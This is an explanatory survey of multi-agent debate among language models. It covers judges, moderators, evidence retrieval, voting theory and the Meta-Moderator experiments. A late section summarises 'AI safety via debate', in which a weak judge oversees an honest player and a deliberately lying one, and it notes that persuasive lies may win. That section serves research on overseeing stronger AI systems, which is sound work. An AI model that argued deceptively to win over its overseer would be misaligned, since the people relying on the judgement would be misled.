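# Judges, moderators and shared evidence in discussions among language models

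## What judges, moderators and shared evidence do in a discussion

In multi-agent debate, two or more language models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own before the system gives a single reply. A language model is a program that produces text in response to a written prompt. Researchers use the term for models that cooperate as well as for models prompted to disagree. Debate takes more computation than asking one model once, but its designers hope that the models will correct each other's mistakes. Many designs also add a judge that decides the outcome, a moderator that steers the discussion, or a search system that supplies documents to argue from.

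### The basic parts

An agent is a language model with a task and some memory of what has happened so far. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) adds planning and tool use to the definition, but in many debates an agent is little more than a model and a prompt that gives it a role. An agent that proposes, defends or revises an answer is a debater.

*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives notation for the remaining parts of a discussion. Each of N debaters first answers the question alone. In round t, every debater reads what the others wrote in round t − 1 and writes a new response. The transcript, H_t, contains the responses up to round t. A decision rule F then turns the transcript into the system's answer, ŷ = F(H_t).

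Every discussion has some decision rule F, even if the paper barely mentions it. F can be a majority vote, which counts the debaters' final answers and ignores their reasoning. It can also be a judge, a model that reads the discussion and writes the verdict, or a consensus requirement, which ends the discussion once enough agents agree. Kaesberg and colleagues use consensus thresholds of more than half, more than 66% and all of the agents.

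### One claim in four set-ups

In an invented example, three agents (A, B and C) in a fact-checking system have to label this claim true or false: "The town of Ostrey closed its public library in 2019 to save money." The claim is false, because the library closed for asbestos removal and reopened a year later.

In the simplest set-up, the models discuss the question and then vote. A and B answer "true" and point to the budget cuts that hit many town libraries in those years. C answers "false" and mentions building work. Each reads the others' responses and answers again, but none changes its position. The result is "true" by two votes to one, and C's reason plays no part in the count.

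A judge can replace the vote. The judge is one more model call that takes the claim and the whole transcript and returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. It may side with C, because C gave a reason about this particular building while A and B cited a general trend. It may equally follow the majority, or whichever agent wrote most fluently. Apart from what it remembers from training, the judge has no way to check whether any building work took place, so it adds only an assessment of the arguments.

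A moderator acts between rounds. Hu and colleagues train a moderator that receives the question and the current round's responses, then outputs either CONTINUE or STOP with a final answer. If the group's vote decides the answer instead, the moderator only controls whether the discussion continues. Faced with a two-to-one split and reasons that do not fit together, it asks for another round. That round lets answers change but does nothing to make them better. B might drop the argument about budgets, which would turn the vote to "false", or C might give way, which would make the group unanimous on the wrong answer.

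The fourth set-up keeps the same vote but changes what the agents can read. A retrieval system searches the web or a document collection and puts the results, called the evidence pool, into the agents' prompts. An early system of this type, *Learning to Break* (2023), drew its pool from Wikipedia and Google, and its agents selected relevant items before making each point. The pool held only brief descriptions of web pages, because full pages were long and noisy. For Ostrey, a search might return council minutes that order the asbestos work and a newspaper column that complains about cuts. The minutes would give A and B a reason to switch. If the search finds only the column, all three agents may give a false answer that is still well grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support it.

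Static retrieval searches once, before the discussion. Iterative retrieval searches again as arguments develop, so C's remark about building work could prompt a new query and bring in the minutes after all.

### Two designs from 2023

Two papers from May 2023 set the pattern for later designs. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used several copies of ChatGPT and no judge. Each copy first answered separately. The program then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, asked for an updated response, and repeated this step. Most experiments used three copies and two rounds.

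Debate, in which agents answer and then revise, raised accuracy on 100 arithmetic expressions from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, and on 100 grade-school word problems from 77.0% to 85.0%. A majority vote among agents that never conferred scored 69.0% and 81.0%. Debate's 12.8-point lead over the vote on arithmetic is well outside the margin of error, but its four-point lead on word problems is about as large as that margin. Agents that answer and then revise also make at least twice as many model calls as agents that answer once, so the vote used less computation.

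Du and colleagues describe agents that almost always converge on one shared answer, and their paper includes voting only as a baseline. The standard account of this design is more definite, saying that peers revise and then vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a later systematic review by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), also classifies it as majority vote. When all three agents agree, the output is the same either way. Du and colleagues also found that the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

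The other template is adversarial. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) tried to fix a fault in self-reflection, the technique of asking a model to criticise and improve its own answer. They called the fault "degeneration of thought", meaning that once a model is confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even when the answer is wrong. To demonstrate it, they forced five rounds of either self-reflection or debate and marked by hand whether each turn disagreed with the one before. Self-reflection produced little disagreement. They suggested that the causes were biases from the training data, rigidity and the absence of outside feedback.

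The worked example is to find how many turns a small circle makes when it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because dividing the large circumference by the small one gives three turns and the trip around the large circle adds another. Under self-reflection, the model reused the division formula and confirmed its answer of three. In the debate, one side pointed out the extra turn and the judge chose four.

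In this protocol, an affirmative debater gives its view, and a negative debater, prompted to disagree, replies with its own reasons and answer. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If it has, the debate ends. If three rounds pass without one, the judge switches to a second mode and extracts an answer from the whole debate history.

On 200 arithmetic questions with misleading intuitive answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a vote over several samples and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% when asked directly, so using a stronger model helped more than adding debate. The disagreement in the debates came largely from the prompt. Liang and colleagues varied how strongly they asked for disagreement and found that a moderate level worked better on translation than an instruction to dispute every point.

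### How common each part is, and what papers call it

Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 papers describing 151 debate designs. A judge appears in 38.4% of the designs, a leader or moderator in 17.2%, and retrieval of outside knowledge in 6.0% (nine designs). The agents settle the final answer collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decides it in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling in a judge only if the agents tie or fail to agree.

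The reviewers conclude that researchers mostly adopted the dominant patterns by convention and seldom compared them with alternatives, so these figures are not evidence that the popular components work. The reviewers' search started from a narrow phrase in one database, followed citations one step in each direction, and stopped in July 2025. It will have missed designs that go by other names, and it includes nothing from the past sixteen months.

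Judges and moderators are hard to tell apart by name. The 39.1% with judge-based authority includes agents that their designers call "moderator", "captain" or "meta-agent". The judge's prompt in Liang and colleagues' system begins "You are a moderator", and the moderator in Hu and colleagues' system gives the final answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judge is prompted to read the transcript and ask each debater a question between rounds, then give a true-or-false verdict at the end, so one agent both steers the discussion and decides the outcome. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) separates these jobs. A moderator receives the other agents' reasoning and starts the next round, while a judge is one of several ways to settle the answer.

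It is safer to distinguish moderating from judging by function. An agent moderates when it changes what the debaters do next and judges when it decides the answer, even if the same agent does both.

"Judge" is also a common term for a model that grades other models' outputs, for instance to rank chatbots. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) surveys such models. They succeed when their scores match those of human raters, while a judge in a debate succeeds when the system's answer is right, so results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

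### Finding out which part helped

Suppose a team builds an Ostrey-style fact-checker with a judge, a moderator and an evidence pool, and it gets 80 claims in 100 right where a single model, asked once, gets 70. (These figures are invented too.) The improvement might come entirely from the documents, or it might come from the judge, the additional rounds, or calling the model a dozen times. Because the team changed everything at once, it can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the improvement.

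An ablation removes one component and runs the system again on the same questions. If accuracy drops to 71% without the documents and to 79% without the judge, the documents contributed more than the judge. A judge has to be replaced with a vote or some other decision rule, because the system would otherwise have no answer, and the result depends on the substitute. Removing a moderator likewise requires choosing a fixed number of rounds. Where one agent holds both roles, as in the 2023 adversarial design, replacing it with a vote also removes early stopping.

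Components can also interact. A judge might be useless when the debaters argue from memory but valuable when it can check their quotations against a document. Describing this interaction well requires running the system with both parts, with each alone and with neither, rather than only removing one part at a time. Earlier studies had changed several settings together, so Kaesberg and colleagues tackled a simpler form of the problem by varying only the decision rule.

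Ablation also leaves the cost uncontrolled, since every component takes its own calls and text with it when it goes. A matched comparison gives both sides the same model, the same evidence and the same computing budget. Budget is harder to pin down than it looks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, asks researchers to log six quantities for each side: tokens (the word fragments that models process) spent on private reasoning, total tokens, money, running time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools, including search engines. He then sorts baselines, the simpler systems that a debate has to beat, into four categories:

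- one answer from one model;
- several independent answers combined without communication, typically by a vote;
- a baseline held to the same declared limit, such as an equal number of tokens;
- a curve of accuracy against spending, on which the debate can be placed at its own cost.

Counting calls alone understates what a debate uses, because agents also read each other. With K agents, T rounds and each agent reading only the previous round, one debate costs as many tokens as k independent samples, where

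k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. The first term counts the calls. The second counts the reading: in every round after the first, each of K agents takes in K − 1 messages. Three agents over three rounds make nine calls, but if prompts and answers are equally long (r = 0.5) they use as many tokens as 15 separate samples.

A debate and its baseline often can't be given exactly equal resources, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not require it. He credits a debate with a gain only if the baseline had at least as much of the declared resource, and rules a gain out if a baseline with no more of it did as well or better. One such baseline is a vote over the debaters' first answers, given before they read one another's, which requires no extra runs. He applies this to results from Choi, Zhu and Li's *Debate or Vote* (2025), averaged over 14 pairings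 of a model with a test. Debate among five agents scored 71.5%, 4.5 points above a single run's 67.0%, but a vote over the same five agents' first answers scored 74.7%.

That reversal is fairly common in the nine studies he audited. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single answer, it did not beat a vote over repeated samples. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the proportion is weak evidence about the literature at large.

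In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with a single agent and with majority voting on 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics, 6.6 on a broad knowledge test and 5.7 on commonsense questions. Against a majority vote over nine independent samples, debate lost its advantage on the first two tests and trailed by 2.3 points on the commonsense questions. The nine samples took as many calls as the debate but fewer tokens, so the vote used, if anything, less compute.

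However, debate sometimes does better than a majority vote. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents debated for five rounds to extract implicit attribute values, which are details that a description suggests without stating. They did better than a majority vote over ten separate runs of the same model. The debate made the same number of calls but used somewhat more tokens and took longer.

Judges and shared evidence each need a separate control. If the debaters can search, the single model must have access to the same documents, or the comparison will measure the effect of retrieval instead of discussion. A useful control for a judge is to have it read several answers from agents that never conferred. Comparing its verdicts with a plain vote over those answers shows what the judge adds. To measure what the discussion adds, researchers can compare those verdicts with the ones the same judge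 gives after reading a real debate, using equal numbers of tokens.

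## What theory says discussion, judging and new evidence can add

A judge that accepts every unanimous answer can differ from a majority vote only when the agents disagree. Its value depends on how often they disagree and how often the majority is right when they do.

### Voting on a two-option question

Suppose three agents each label a claim true or false. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which uses votes to classify speakers at council meetings, gives the general formula. For an odd number M of agents with accuracy p,

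P(majority right) = Σ C(M, k) p^k (1 − p)^(M − k), summed over k from (M + 1)/2 to M

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of M. Five agents reach 68.3%. If p is above one half, the figure approaches 100% as the group grows, which is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

The three agents split two to one in 72% of cases, and the majority is right in 60% of those splits. If a judge picks the right side in a fraction q of splits, the system's accuracy is 0.216 + 0.72q. This equals the majority vote's accuracy at q = 0.6 and reaches 72.0% at q = 0.7. It can't exceed 93.6%, because all three agents are wrong in 6.4% of cases.

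The more accurate the debaters are, the more accurate a judge must be to improve on their majority vote. When three independent agents are each right with probability p and they split, the majority is also right with probability p. At p = 0.8, the judge therefore has to be right in more than 80% of splits, which are also rarer than with less accurate agents (48% of cases). A judge also needs stronger reasons to side with a lone dissenter than with a larger minority. Among five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time, a three-to-two majority is right 60% of the time and a four-to-one majority 77%.

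### When agents make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose that the three agents give one shared answer, as a single agent would, in half of all cases and answer independently in the other half. The correlation between any two agents is then 0.5. The vote scores 62.4%, and its gain over a single agent is half what it was before. The agents also disagree half as often, in 36% of cases, and a perfect judge reaches only 76.8%. Correlated errors hurt the judge as well as the vote, because they leave fewer disagreements to settle.

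A common summary is the effective number of voters,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters. It never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of only 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, the vote share of a thousand agents is no steadier than that of about ten independent ones. Real correlations can be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models that graded other models' outputs was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and its accuracy fell 8 to 22 points short of what independent voters would have achieved.

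Separate samples from one model correlate for a simpler reason: some questions are harder than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as samples accumulate, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the rest averages 60%, and three votes raise that to 62.4%. An unlimited number of votes would lower it to 50%, because the vote would then get every hard question wrong. A judge also needs less accuracy to beat the vote here, since the majority of three is right in only 56% of splits.

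When a question has many possible wrong answers, mistakes spread among them rarely outvote the right answer, but models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. That last figure is weak evidence of how much a judge could add, because 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, with no good argument to help a judge pick it out.

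### Why discussion can leave accuracy where it was

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, modelled debate as a process in which agents count one another's answers. It works like this:

1. Each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer. Weights of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one amount to a 60% belief in the right one.
2. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of proportions) with those weights, then draws an answer from those probabilities. On average it gives each answer in proportion to its weight. The two draws stand for a model's uncertainty and for the randomness in its output.
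3. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every visible agent, itself included, that gave that answer.

Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer and W its total weight, so that the right answer has weight pW. The agent now reads m answers. If the agents who wrote them hold the same belief p on average, about mp of the answers should be right, and the expected new belief is

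(pW + mp) / (W + m) = p.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Belief still moves in any particular debate. With weights of 6 and 4, it starts at 60%. After three answers, it rises to 9/13 (69%) if all three are right and falls to 6/13 (46%) if all three are wrong. Over many debates, it averages 60%.

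The theorem concerns individual beliefs, and the group's vote can still get worse. All three agents update on the same answers, so their errors become correlated. In this example, one round of discussion lowers the vote's accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. With starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which let peers sway each agent far more, accuracy drops to 62.6%.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. Agents in a line or a ring may not, but breaking the condition doesn't by itself move beliefs towards the truth. Choi and colleagues describe three agents in a line that all start with a 50% belief in the correct answer, and only an agent at one end answers correctly. After updating, the middle agent's belief is 40% and the average belief it reads is 38%, so its belief is then expected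 to fall. Mixing agents with different beliefs isn't enough either, because the group's average belief is still a martingale if they all read each other and have equal total weight.

Discussion raises accuracy on average only if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues ensured this by freezing any agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%, but this method needs the answer key. Their practical substitutes had agents keep or copy the majority's answer. These raised the average over seven tests from 73.3% to about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a plain vote with no discussion.

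Other researchers have proposed different sources of drift. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents state their confidence, and expected belief in the right answer rises if confidence correlates with correctness. In that model, more varied first answers raise the starting chance of success but create no drift. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read, and belief in the right answer drifts upwards if the criticism tends to favour the truth.

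All these repairs add something the original model leaves out. Its agents read answers but not the reasons for them, so an answer backed by a proof that anyone could check counts for as much as a guess.

Voting beat debate on average in Choi and colleagues' tests, but the results were uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, five agents scored 99.0% on arithmetic by voting and 76.0% after two rounds of debate. When arithmetic and grade-school word problems are left out, the two methods nearly tied, as the neutral model predicts. Debate led by 70.3% to 69.1% with Qwen and trailed by 64.7% to 66.1% with Llama 3.1-8B.

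The drop in accuracy on arithmetic doesn't fit a martingale. Qwen agents averaged 81.4% when they worked alone and 54.0% in the first recorded debate round, but a martingale would have stayed at 81.4%. Choi and colleagues describe accuracy from that round onwards as essentially flat. This is true of most of their results, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. Debate did less harm to stronger models. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with and without it on four tests.

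The scoring method can also change which approach wins. On the word problems, the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7% when agents had to put their answers in a fixed format, but debate won by 75.3% to 67.0% with the looser answer-reading code from Du and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Small leads for debate in early papers may partly reflect tidier formatting in later rounds.

Debate among newer models may also depart from neutrality by improving their answers. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, while copies of Qwen3-4B improved from round to round.

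### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Their agents are called judges because they grade answers, but they debate as equals and decide by majority vote.

In this model, every response comes from a "latent concept", which is a way of interpreting the task. For the Ostrey library, one concept might be "councils close libraries to save money" and another "this building had a fault". An agent that reads a set of responses Z to task x updates its belief in each concept θ by Bayes' rule:

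P(θ | x, Z) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × the product of P(z | θ) over all responses z in Z.

The proof needs these assumptions:

- Agents are more likely to answer correctly under the true concept than under any other.
- The task itself is more likely under the true concept.
- No agent rules out any concept at the start.
- Once the concept is fixed, each response depends only on that concept and the agent's own parameters, and the responses are independent of one another.
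- At least one first-round response is a "seed", meaning that it fits the true concept better than any other concept.

From these, Hu, Tan and colleagues argue that a round containing a seed leads to higher expected accuracy in the next round than one without. Accuracy then rises each round until the final answer is more accurate than a vote on the first responses.

The argument has two gaps. First, other responses can outweigh a seed. If one response is twice as likely under the true concept, and two others are each twice as likely under a false one, the combined evidence is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, and belief moves towards the false concept. Second, the comparison with voting understates the benefit of voting. The proof treats the initial vote as no more accurate than the average agent, apart from an error term that supposedly becomes negligible in large groups. For independent agents who are right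 60% of the time, that term is the whole benefit of voting, which is 4.8 points with three agents and grows towards 40 points as the group expands. The argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that debate beats a vote if it raises individual accuracy by more than voting would have gained.

Their experiments fit that weaker claim. With seven agents and up to ten rounds, debate scored higher than the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, lower in six and the same in one. Its largest gain was 4.1 points and its largest loss was 7.8. Debate also used far more computation.

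Hu, Tan and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop. After each round, they count how many of the seven agents are right on each question and fit a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to those counts. In a Beta-Binomial, each question has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and the number of correct agents varies around that rate. Two components are useful because debate pushes groups towards having either all seven agents right or none. They then compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between this round's cumulative distribution of success rates and the last round's. The debate ends when this gap stays below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds.

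The rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point compared with running all ten. However, it improves little on a simpler policy. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it ran for four to eight rounds and was at most 0.6 points more accurate than always stopping after three. Applying it also requires knowing which agents are right, so developers can use it to choose a number of rounds on labelled questions but can't apply it directly to a new one. A stable distribution may also just mean that the agents have settled on wrong answers.

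### Where the two models part

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats the results as describing two regimes. Discussion is neutral when the agents are symmetrical, and corrective when some response carries a stronger signal. The simplest example of the second regime is when at least one initial response is correct.

Having a correct answer in the group isn't enough, though. In the opening example, 93.6% of groups contain at least one correct answer, yet under Choi and colleagues' rules the expected belief doesn't move. The models differ in what an agent does with a response. In one, it counts the answer, and in the other, it weighs how well the whole response fits each interpretation. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether agents can recognise sound reasoning that they failed to produce themselves.

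Some evidence suggests that agents' responses to challenges can partly show which agent is right. In *SVR-MAD*, Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on olympiad mathematics and ranked them by how often they kept their answers after reading a challenge. On problems where only one agent had started out right, the top-ranked agent was right 47% to 49% of the time, compared with 17% for a random pick. On problems where the agents had initially disagreed, a system that used this ranking scored 42.8% with one model and 41.5% with another, while a vote scored 36.7% and 31.8%. The system used about 1.8 and 4.5 times as many tokens as the vote, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

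### Why new evidence is different

Agents can reinterpret the evidence they have, but discussion can't supply evidence that none of them holds. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. If B is produced from A, and C from B alone, then I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B).

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies it to discussions in which the agents see the evidence once, at the start. Each round works only from the previous round's output, so information about the evidence can't grow. This limit no longer applies if the agents consult the evidence again. Many debates keep the documents in every prompt, which lets an agent recover a detail that it missed. Even then, nothing the agents write can carry more information about the truth than the question, the documents and the models already contain.

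The limit applies to information and constrains accuracy much less. An arithmetic question contains everything needed to answer it, but a model may still get it wrong until another agent points out the mistake. The argument is strongest when a deciding fact is missing, like the council minutes in the Ostrey example. More rounds of discussion can't supply that fact, but a new search or an agent that already has the minutes might.

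Private documents can also make errors less alike. In Li, Tao and colleagues' *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), each agent's error combines a part from shared documents, with weight s, and a part from its own documents, with weight 1 − s. If the two parts vary equally and private errors are independent, the correlation between two agents is

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

The formula gives 1 when everything is shared, 0.94 at s = 0.8 and 0.5 at s = 0.5, so a small private share makes little difference. It is optimistic for copies of one model, because it has no term for mistakes that come from the model itself. It also ignores the accuracy an agent may lose by seeing fewer documents. Still, different inputs can help even when the model is the same. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, three classifiers used one model with different inputs, and their majority vote scored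 87.7%, higher than any of them alone.

Private evidence helps the group only if it reaches the other agents. An agent that reports an estimate of 95% reveals that its documents strongly support one answer, and an agent that gives reasons can also tell the others what the documents contain. Li and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that agents who exchange only numerical estimates cannot gain information and have to share reasons.

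### Why a weak judge might still decide well

A judge who knows less than the debaters can learn from their discussion. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to assess directly. Two agents give answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

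Their example is counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes 20 steps. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

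Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how debate can help a judge. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, since real models aren't perfect players.

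They also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar committed to their answers and took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Without the commitment, that fell to 74.4%. Neither player could fake a pixel, which is a large advantage over ordinary argument. The experiment had no condition in which one player chose all the pixels, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from opposition and how much from well-chosen evidence.

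The theory assumes that the judge can settle the last step and that the opponent can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues worried that people might favour what they already believe. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win on questions such as which immigration policy is better.

### Predictions that experiments can test

- A judge will beat a vote only if it picks the right side of splits more often than the majority does. Studies should report accuracy on splits separately, along with any unanimous answers that the judge overturns.
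- If agents mostly count answers, more rounds with the same model and documents will leave individual accuracy flat and make errors more alike. If they recognise good reasoning, accuracy will rise, mainly on problems where a solution is easier to check than to find.
- Retrieval will help most when a deciding fact is missing, and it should help a single model too. Without new searches or private documents, later rounds should contain few new facts.
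- Splitting documents among agents will help only if the useful contents reach the others, and if that outweighs what each agent loses by reading less.
- A weak judge will gain more from two opposed debaters than from one adviser when it can check the disputed point, for instance against a verified quotation. The gain should shrink as the judge's own knowledge approaches the debaters'.

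## Experiments that change only who decides

Keeping the debaters fixed and changing only the decision rule directly tests whether a judge settles disagreements better than a vote. Few researchers have done this. The fullest attempt is Meta-Moderator, whose judge also decides when the debate ends.

### How Meta-Moderator works

Hu and colleagues use two copies of a small model as debaters and allow up to five rounds. The moderator's input, called the "state", holds only the question and the two latest responses, so the moderator sees nothing from earlier rounds unless a debater repeats it. After each round, the moderator outputs either CONTINUE, or STOP with a final answer. If the rounds run out without a STOP, it gives the answer in response to a separate prompt.

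To train the moderator, Hu and colleagues ran debates on 1,000 questions, half of them grade-school word problems and half multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They cut each debate into single rounds. The moderator practised on these snapshots and earned a reward with three parts:

- Format earns 1 for CONTINUE alone or for STOP with a properly marked answer, 0.5 for STOP without one, and 0 for anything else.
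- Control earns a reward for stopping when at least one debater has the right answer, or for continuing when neither does.
- Answer earns 1 for stopping with the right answer.

The last two parts need the answer key, so they exist only during training.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns these rewards into changes to the model. For each snapshot, the moderator samples eight outputs. Each output with reward R gets an advantage

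A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

Suppose that one debater is right and that the control reward is worth one point. Five outputs stop with the right answer (3 points each), two stop with the wrong one (2 points) and one continues (1 point). The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are +0.71, −0.71 and −2.12. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than 20% in one update. Hu and colleagues ran 3,000 updates.

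This reward mostly trains the moderator to recognise a right answer that a debater has already given, which is a narrower job than the word "moderator" suggests. Each snapshot is scored separately, so when both debaters are wrong, the moderator earns the control reward for continuing even if another round would achieve nothing. Working out the right answer itself would earn the moderator no more than continuing.

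### What the swap showed

Hu and colleagues tested the rules on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AMC), a broader set of hard mathematics problems (MATH500), yes-or-no questions that need several steps (StrategyQA) and multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects (MMLU). They used 83 questions for AMC and 500 for each of the others. These are the percentages correct with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in every role:

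| Who decides | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reasoning step by step, no debate | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Vote | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| Consensus | 81.8 | 22.9 | 27.2 | 69.8 | 64.0 |
| Prompted judge | 80.0 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

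The prompted judge beat the vote by 29 questions on MATH500 and lost to it by 17 on StrategyQA. The first gap is probably not due to chance, but the second could be. On the other three tests, the two differed by a point or less. In a rerun with three debaters, the judge beat the vote on all five tests, including StrategyQA (69.6% against 68.2%). With Qwen-2.5-7B in every role, it tied on GSM8K and won the other four. The original StrategyQA loss is therefore weak evidence that a judge can check a calculation but not supply a missing fact.

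Averaged over the five tests, the debate with a prompted judge scored 52.8%, the same as a single Llama agent reasoning step by step.

With Llama, the trained moderator had the best score on every test, 2.5 to 8.0 points above the vote. Without training, the same moderator prompt gave scores close to those of the other rules and often used nearly all the available rounds. Training improved the moderator's score in every main result except Qwen on MMLU, where the untrained version led by 70.6% to 69.8%.

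Hu and colleagues also counted how often the moderator rejected a right answer that a debater had proposed. The untrained moderator did so in 185 of the 1,404 cases where a debater had the right answer, and the trained moderator in 45 of 1,362, so training didn't produce debates with more right answers in them. The trained moderator never gave a right answer that neither debater had proposed, while the untrained one did so 17 times, all on the two harder mathematics tests.

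Choosing when to stop and choosing the answer depended on each other. Hu and colleagues' trained moderator scored 72.0% on StrategyQA when it did both. Its score fell to 62.0% when the debate was fixed at three rounds and it only picked the answer, and to 66.2% when it only chose the stopping point and a vote picked the answer. One example suggests why timing matters. Both debaters began with the correct option, "friendship". The untrained moderator asked for more rounds, one debater switched to "luxury" after eliminating the other options, and the moderator picked "luxury". The trained moderator stopped while both debaters were still right.

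### How far to trust the comparison

Two debaters who disagree can't form a majority, and Hu and colleagues don't say how their vote broke ties. This matters because disagreements are where a judge and a vote can differ. If the program took the first debater's answer, the judge only had to beat an arbitrary choice. Other researchers state their rules. Kaesberg and colleagues hold another round after a tie and eventually use the first agent's answer if the tie persists. *ARLArena* (2026) uses an odd number of agents and picks an answer at random if no majority forms by the last round.

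The rerun with three debaters answers much of this objection. Three debaters can reach an outright majority, and the trained moderator still beat the vote by 3.2 to 12.0 points.

A second worry is that the judge may score higher partly because it reformats answers. With Qwen, the vote and consensus scores were identical on four of the five tests, which suggests that the debaters seldom ended in disagreement. Yet the prompted judge got 36 of the 83 AMC questions right and the vote only 22. Either the judge overruled many answers that both debaters shared, or it restated answers in a form that the scoring program could read. The results with larger debaters favor the reformatting explanation. When Qwen-3-30B debated MATH500 problems, a vote scored 30.4% and a trained Llama-3.1-8B moderator 59.6%. That Llama model solves only 33.6% of the problems alone, so it probably wasn't reasoning better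 than debaters nearly four times its size. Formatting is a weaker explanation for the gains on StrategyQA and MMLU, where the answer is a single word or letter.

The AMC results deserve little weight. The test has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 percentage points. The 25.2% reported for the vote doesn't match any whole number of correct answers. The closest is 21, which is also the judge's score, and the trained moderator got 23.

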